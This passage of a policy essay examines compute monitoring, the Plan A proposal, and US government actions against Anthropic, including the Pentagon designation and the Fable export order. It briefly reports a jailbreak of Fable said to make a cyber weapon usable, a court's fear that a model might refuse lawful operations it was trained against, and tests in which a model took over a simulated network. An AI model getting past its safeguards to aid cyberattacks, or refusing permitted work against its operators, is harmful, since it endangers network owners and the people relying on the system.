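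Chips could do some of the monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that report how much compute a job used without exposing the model. They might also report how they are connected, since a frontier training run needs very fast links between its chips.

These proofs are the least developed of the tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. Alexander estimates one to two years. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was still recommending that somebody coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre.

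Elaborate proof of compliance matters most between governments that expect each other to cheat. A national regulator could manage with less, because American officials, for example, could inspect an American data centre, question its engineers under oath and prosecute anyone who lied.

### One training run, five years later

Reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so one chip completes roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. At $40,000 each, the price that Alexander gives, the chips would cost about $1.3 billion. Very few organisations could assemble such a cluster, and it would be hard to hide.

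But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed after *t* years is 32,000 divided by *g* to the power *t*.

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
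| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 |
| 5 | 130 | 4 |

At the slower rate, the cluster shrinks in five years from an industrial site to something a university department could own. At the faster rate, it fits in half of a standard eight-chip server.

The rate is the most important assumption. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or slightly less than a threefold gain each year. The estimate ranged from five to fourteen months. After five years, a developer would need 8 chips at the fastest rate or 1,650 at the slowest, so the figure of 130 is too uncertain to treat as a forecast.

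The calculation also assumes that the improvements work on small clusters as well as large ones, that outsiders learn about them, and that the developer has suitable training data. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposals estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Four H100s also have only 320 gigabytes of memory between them, too little to train a very large model in the usual way. Other simplifications make the result too high. The calculation assumes the same chip throughout, although newer chips are faster, and it allows only 90 days, although a developer could take a year and use a quarter as many chips.

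The law's threshold is based on operations, not abilities. In the threefold case, the run on 130 chips would use about 4 × 10²³ operations, so it would fall below a threshold still set at 10²⁶. Congress would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 243 to cover that run, or by a factor of nearly 7,800 in the sixfold case.

The number of regulated companies would grow even if the threshold stayed the same. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $220 million after five years, and many more companies could afford it. To keep the hardware cost at $1.3 billion, Congress would have to raise the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

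A regulator can therefore keep the scope of its monitoring small only if it raises the threshold as the frontier advances. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about "draconian" monitoring applies to a regulator that lowers the threshold.

### Plan A and the controlled-drug comparison

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the fullest recent proposal for monitoring compute. It goes well beyond anything before Congress. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

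Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove which code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from sales records and the size of the buildings that house them.

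If the world had 10 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, more than four times as many as a run of 10²⁶ operations needs. The plan tolerates this on the assumption that the legal frontier will be far ahead by then. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, one of the plan's authors put the chance that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 at around 10%. The same author put the chance that the agreement itself would collapse or badly weaken at about 50%.

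Several critics called the chip rules "Orwellian". Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) by comparing the rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies also have to register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. He guessed that if American industries were ranked by how annoying their regulations are, Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to about the 95th. A chip expert he consulted guessed that it would move from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

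The comparison works well for factories but less well for customers, because drug control does record individual users. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Chip control could avoid recording individual users only while the important chips stay in data centres. Alexander also acknowledges that a ban can justify intrusive policing, as when the ban on cocaine led to police raids and street searches. Those followed from a product small enough to carry in a pocket. A rack of AI chips is far larger, but four chips in an office would be much closer to that size.

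Alexander doubts that enforcement would ever reach home computers. The largest successful training run across separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of the frontier's scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If the total amount of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan suggests limiting production with tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI, or both. Alexander expects the total to double in the mid-2030s if there is no economic boom.

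These figures are reassuring for today's frontier models and algorithms, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching the same model after five years would take only 0.02% to 0.04% of the world's devices. Coordinating those devices over home internet connections would still be extremely difficult, which reduces the danger. Redesigning consumer chips to prevent AI training would also be awkward, since graphics and AI use much the same arithmetic. A manufacturer could more easily make a chip slow at training than make training impossible.

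Plan A also tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, and *Introducing Plan A* admits that the agreement could not survive if academic-grade hardware became enough to train a dangerous model. Stopping that improvement completely, Alexander writes, might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic called for such measures, including security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. To enforce them, a government would have to monitor scientists' conversations as well as their chips. The project replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but that it was open to a stricter plan if the political will existed.

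### What the January chip rule requires

Alexander also argues that the government has already adopted controls like Plan A's without anyone complaining. He lists identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, limits on sharing trained models, physical security standards, and laboratory tests of the chips, and says the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them" in January 2026.

The rule he refers to is narrower than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse such exports. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets the conditions, so the rule loosened a near-ban. The conditions don't apply to companies that buy the same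 chips for use in the United States.

Within its scope, the rule is demanding. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely. It must also list any intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who belong to companies with headquarters there. A cloud provider using the chips needs the bureau's permission to pass models trained on them to undisclosed customers. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before shipment. It can test a sample from each batch, though Alexander implies that it must test every chip.

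The bureau expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, so the rule is good evidence that officials can demand detailed information about chips and their remote users from a small number of exporters. But silence about a rule for Chinese buyers does little to show that Americans have accepted similar checks at home, or would accept them.

### Open models and network taps

From 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but not surveillance, because the government would stop large companies from producing the models and would not search anyone's computer for old ones. He also doubts that companies will keep giving models away. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and he asks whether anyone would give away one that cost $10 billion. But many companies want to keep the option. Simon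 Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which Microsoft organised and dated 24 July. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

Alexander's answer does not address the ban's indirect effect on privacy. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with a provider. If the best models exist only in data centres, everyone who wants to use them has to go through a company that could keep a record of their questions.

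The strongest objection to Plan A is based on how much it would let governments read. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would route nearly all AI use through data centres where governments had physical taps on the network and could read the traffic. The essay predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI by then, so officials could in principle read almost anything that mattered. It compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

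Alexander responds to privacy worries by saying that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning that the company would not store what users type. But as the essay describes it, the plan limits strict zero retention to computing equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic form, and up to 100 billion with none. If every category were full, the strict guarantee would apply to about one-millionth of the computing. According to the essay, Plan A also contains elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to stop a government from ignoring the privacy rules.

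A co-author of Plan A conceded in reply that it would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with zero retention for a much larger share of use. He agreed that governments might adopt a more authoritarian version, but thought the same was true of every alternative, and that having more companies and countries at the frontier would make abuse harder. His concession suggests that the most intrusive parts are not essential to controlling compute, but it gives no reason why a government that wanted those parts would agree to leave them out.

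Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, thinks Plan A's checks would detect a country that broke the agreement but would not prevent the state from abusing its new access. The AI Futures Project quotes this complaint in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and answers that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see it too.

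That answer understates the change. American officials who want the contents of an account normally need a court order or the provider's cooperation, and both take effort. A permanent tap would remove much of that effort. The sealed-room design described above could restore some of it if the equipment released only a pass-or-fail result. But users would depend on whoever controlled the equipment, and they could not inspect it themselves.

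Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objected that Plan A would violate the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan, replied that American governments already violate that spirit more seriously and for worse reasons. He also said that people who equate compute controls with dictatorship mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. That doubt probably does explain much of the disagreement, since people won't accept such inspections to prevent something they consider fictional. But people who expect superintelligence also have reason to fear a government that can read everyone's AI traffic.

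### What chatbot companies see

Chatbot providers can already read their users' conversations without an order from a regulator. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm, which was their threshold for doing so. After the attack, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when they should report users.

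Alexander tells this story to argue that the worst surveillance people fear from AI regulation is already here. OpenAI's review of the account supports him, but its decision not to call the police shows that suspicious chats do not automatically reach the government. A law requiring companies to report them would be a large change. The pressure for such a law came from a shooting and had nothing to do with chip registers or frontier model testing.

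Whether a safety rule leads to this kind of monitoring depends on what it requires of the developer. To check whether a model gives instructions for making anthrax, testers can ask it themselves. But if the law made the developer responsible for stopping every user who seeks such instructions, the developer would have to screen everyone's messages. Software can screen messages without storing them, but it would miss someone who spread a plan over many harmless-looking conversations. To catch that person, the developer would have to store the conversations and link them to an identity.

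Mass screening also produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. Its software catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 495 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people, so roughly one alert in a thousand would be correct. These figures are invented, but any search for rare offenders in a large population has this problem.

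The law can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times was suing the company over copyright. The order had nothing to do with safety, and it lasted several months. A company that never stores a conversation has much less to hand over, so zero retention protects users better than a promise to delete later.

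A rule based on nationality would be another reason to identify users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, according to The Future Society's *European AI Compute*. An internet address shows only roughly where a user is, and people can disguise it. It can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague, or identify an American working in Paris. To obey such an order precisely, a provider would have to check everyone's passport or similar document, including those of Americans, who would need to prove they were exempt. Business customers would have to check their employees, and companies that build apps on the model would have to check their own users. The provider could avoid these checks only by withdrawing the model from everyone.

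The January chip rule is much easier to follow because it concerns where companies are headquartered and a limited list of remote users. A nationality rule for a consumer chatbot would require more identity checks than registering every AI chip in the country, even though it might look like a simple restriction on foreigners.

### Fifty years of bank reports

Banks offer the best evidence of what happens when a government makes private companies report on their customers. American banks must verify who their customers are, report cash transactions above $10,000, and file a suspicious activity report, without telling the customer, when they suspect a crime. Alexander exaggerates when he says his bank would alert the government if he bought a $9.99 sandwich from an Iranian. Banks generally have to report suspicious activity only when it involves at least $5,000, although sanctions rules have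 no minimum.

In the 2023 fiscal year, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

Investigators use only a small proportion of the reports that banks file. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute had a reason to publish a low number, because banks want less paperwork. Banks also don't always hear when an investigator uses their reports, so the true figure may be higher.

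But the reports do help to solve crimes. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, say that the main suspect had appeared in a bank filing in nearly nine out of ten cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. This is compatible with the low rates of use, because a small share of the reports can help most investigations. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the filings.

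Copying the bank reporting system for AI would be dangerous for two reasons. Regulators can punish a bank for failing to report a criminal but rarely for reporting an innocent customer, so banks report customers whenever they are in doubt. An AI company facing the same penalties would report novelists who research murders and students who ask about viruses. Messages to a chatbot can also reveal far more than payments do, including an illness, a political plan or an imagined crime.

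The other problem is the $10,000 threshold, which has not changed since the 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Inflation has extended the rule to smaller transactions without the government ever having to announce that it wanted to watch them. Cheaper chips would likewise extend a rule with a fixed compute threshold to less expensive AI projects, and much faster.

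## Whether governments turn powers over AI to other ends

The United States had no frontier AI regulator in 2026, but its government twice used other powers to restrict Anthropic. In March the Pentagon declared the company a security risk after it refused to permit two military uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreigners' access to its two most capable models.

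The cases involve two roles of the state. A government regulates AI when it limits what other people may build, sell or do. It uses AI when it applies the technology to its own work, such as intelligence or policing. A law can restrict either role without restricting the other.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. The Pentagon accepted those limits when it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

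That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It did not consider Claude reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and it argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these purchases into a detailed record of almost anyone's life.

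The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Commanders need to know that a system will work, and a company that reserves the right to refuse a lawful operation could fail them when they most need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon the company did not object.

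On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon's four-page justification is dated 2 March, three days after those posts. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say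 they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the statutes' definitions of a supply chain risk differ.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
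| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Who heard the case | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the Pentagon could test each new version before using it. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would be enough, and Lin found no sign that he had considered any. The law did not allow him to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

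Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Lin blocked both the designation under that statute and the wider boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Pentagon's supporters thought she had misunderstood what a military customer needs. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he agreed that courts should review national security claims, but argued that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

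The D.C. Circuit accepted much of that argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, so the Pentagon reasonably feared that a defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

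The majority's account explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence. That wider ban was an issue in the California case, and Lin's explanation fits it better.

Both rulings remain in force because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, but it may not enforce the general boycott. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed three major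 rulings for the executive since 2018.

If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, it could affect many other companies. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority held that such training can count as manipulation even when the motive is good. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could use the same reasoning against a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection.

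### The Fable order

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

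The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

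Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. The company said that the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge how serious the flaw was.

There are good reasons to take the government's concern seriously. British tests had already shown that an earlier Mythos model could take over a simulated company network. And if Amazon was the source of the warning, it gave it despite having a financial reason to keep quiet, as a large investor in Anthropic.

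But officials did not treat similar models alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. According to Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *Leviathan Waking*, Sacks had said in the spring that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. Hegseth welcomed the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

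Officials also disagreed about what would end the restriction. Sacks described a flaw that Anthropic could have repaired, but an official quoted by Axios gave a condition that Anthropic could do nothing to meet. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

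The legal basis was uncertain. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable online receives only answers, not the model's parameters, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as a release. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as one, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

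Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy many of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners excludes compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries and did not identify any military use.

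Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework, but he agreed that it was far from clear whether using a model remotely was an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. The government later lifted the order. Judges often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply, so the court may not decide whether Commerce had the power to issue this one.

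### The promise of no licensing

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for the voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The testing programme did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable. A company relying on the text could reasonably have concluded that it did not need permission.

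The two orders do not formally contradict each other, because Section 3(c) limits only what the executive order itself authorises, and Commerce was using a separate export statute. The promise therefore offered less protection than it seemed to, since it never prevented officials from using other legal powers to reach the same result. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time.

When Trump signed the order, Ball warned that it created licensing in practice. After the Fable dispute, he wrote that every frontier developer needed the government's explicit approval, whatever the official policy was. He placed some of the blame on Anthropic, which had made itself a political enemy of the administration and then, in his view, read a voluntary programme too literally. Even if he is right about the company's judgement, officials have enormous discretion when developers can discover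 a rule only by guessing what those officials want.

### Whether a statute would replace these powers

In both cases, an administration that said it opposed licensing intervened anyway. It took a model off the market, and it used a supply chain security law against an American company that had criticised it. Opponents of regulation can argue that if officials will go this far with powers meant for other purposes, Congress should not give them one designed for AI. Some people who distrust regulators also distrusted the Pentagon in the Anthropic case. The Cato Institute joined a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

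Ball and Rozenshtein, who also supported Anthropic in court, draw a different lesson. Ball compares the Fable order with a decision by the FDA, which can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed. The agency must explain the rejection in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but he thinks institutions with fixed procedures would protect companies from politicians' impulses. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Transformer accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls the June version the worst form of it, imposed after release and without an agreed threshold.

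Their argument needs one correction, because in both cases the government acted, or claimed to act, under statutes that Congress had written for other problems. A better comparison is between a broad law that officials adapt to AI and a specific law that defines when they may act.

The Pentagon litigation is unusually good evidence that narrow definitions can restrain officials, at least once a case reaches court. The same officials took the same position towards the same company under two laws. They lost under the law that required an adversary and won under the one that covered "any person". Having different judges may also have affected the results. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, although a Republican president had appointed Henderson too. Still, the majority relied on the difference in wording.

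A new AI law would not necessarily replace the old powers. Suppose that before June, Congress had passed a law requiring the government to test frontier models against published limits, give written reasons for blocking one, and allow a quick appeal. Commerce could have used that procedure against Fable, and Anthropic could have contested the evidence. But the export letter would still have been available. It was faster and required no public explanation, so an official with weak evidence or a grudge would have had strong reason to prefer it.

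A specific law might make judges more sceptical of such shortcuts. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had declined to authorise seizures. But a new law might not have this effect when an existing statute arguably covers the president's action, and courts often defer to the executive on security. A new law would reliably displace the old powers over model releases only if Congress also restricted them.

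A regulator could give the government another way to put pressure on AI companies, and the danger would depend on the regulator's powers. If Anthropic had needed a licence in February, Trump could have pressed the licensing agency to withhold it. He was already threatening to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate while agencies phased out its products. Duties lighter than licensing would have given him far less to threaten the company with.

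No frontier safety law would have settled the Pentagon dispute either, because it was between a customer and a supplier. Any government that buys AI can put pressure on the companies that sell it. Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

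Future abuse may also be harder to prove, because a more careful official would leave no record of the motive. Lin could infer a motive because Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media and Michael wrote some of it down.

### Telephone records under section 215

The history of American telephone surveillance weakens the argument that a statute and a court are enough. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court for business records. From 2006 the records had to be relevant to an authorised investigation. That year the court accepted the government's theory that nearly every American's call records were relevant to terrorism, because investigators might find a useful link among them. Phone companies then sent the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who had called whom, when, and for how long.

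Under the programme's rules, analysts could search the records only if they had a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, and the court renewed its permission about every 90 days. But in 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The court tightened its supervision and allowed the collection to continue.

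Most Americans learned of the programme only in June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, investigated with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

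A federal appeals court also found in May 2015 that the programme went beyond what the law allowed. Congress replaced it the next month, and bulk collection stopped that November. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected with particular suspects. This narrower system still collected more than 500 million records in 2017, from about 40 targets. The NSA shut it down after errors repeatedly gave it records it had no right to hold, and section 215 itself expired in March 2020.

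This case supports the critics' fear of expanding power more strongly than either Anthropic case does. With a judge's approval, officials interpreted the word "relevant" as permission to collect almost everything. A regulator with power to demand any records relevant to AI safety could try the same with chatbot conversations.

Secrecy also makes government action harder to challenge. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, had money for lawyers, and won a preliminary court order within a month. Telephone customers could not challenge a programme they had never heard of, and the companies that handed over their records had little reason to fight for them. An AI regulator that put pressure on a developer would therefore face a better-informed opponent than one that secretly collected data on the developer's users.

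But the government eventually gave up the power, which is some evidence against the view that surveillance can only grow. Publicity, an independent board, a court hearing with lawyers on both sides, and an expiry date all contributed. Even so, bulk collection continued for nine years after the secret court first approved it.

### Registration and content tests in China

China's rules on generative AI have covered political speech from the beginning. They took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

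A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering a list of risks, which begins with violations of socialist values and also includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and invasions of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore has to train its model to give political answers that the government will accept, because a model that avoided politics altogether would not comply.

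These methods look much like those of the British safety testers. The equipment and skills needed to test whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax would work equally well to test whether it will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. An agency could switch from one purpose to the other by changing the questions, so it matters a great deal who can add questions and whether the public can read them.

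China is weaker evidence that a safety regulator would drift into censorship. Its government controlled the press and the internet long before chatbots existed, and it stated its political aims openly in its AI rules. American courts would probably strike down a law that dictated which political opinions private chatbots express.

The US government has nevertheless used its purchasing to try to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't apply to models sold to the public. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a developer that wants government contracts may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

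### When the state is also a user

The surveillance that critics fear most would come from the state as a user of AI. The Pentagon said it wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, though it did not say that it planned to monitor Americans en masse. Under those terms, the public's protection depends on what the law allows. Until the dispute, the clearest barrier specific to Claude was a clause in a private contract that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and that another supplier might not demand.

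Keeping the government out of AI regulation would not strengthen that barrier. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, the same contract language would automatically exclude it, and no company would need a veto over military decisions. The EU's AI Act takes a step in this direction by restricting police use of live facial recognition in public places, although it permits exceptions and doesn't cover systems used solely for the military or national security.

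The two roles become harder to separate when one agency has both. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA test frontier models. The NSA also spies on foreign governments. It began deploying Mythos in the spring of 2026, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency has the technical skill to judge a hacking model, but it may also want the model's capabilities for itself.

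The NSA has faced that conflict before. For years it knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret so that it could break into foreign computers. Hackers obtained its attack tool and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An agency that finds a similar capability in an unreleased AI model would have to choose between warning the developer and keeping the discovery for its own use, and the developer might never find out about that decision.

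## What existing law and voluntary commitments leave uncovered

The United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. Courts, consumer protection officials and industry regulators have dealt with the harms those products cause. Thierer and Chilson, in their essay for the R Street Institute, see no reason to treat AI differently. The agencies that regulate medicines, road vehicles and consumer products can already take dangerous products off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its state counterparts can pursue companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly. If a serious risk remained, Thierer and Chilson would look first to an existing agency with experience in the field.

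The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman took a similar view on a 2023 panel, arguing that governments should regulate outcomes, such as housing discrimination, not the technology. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University replied that existing laws have gaps, according to TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*. She wanted agencies to find out what they could already handle before anyone created a new agency.

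### What general law can reach

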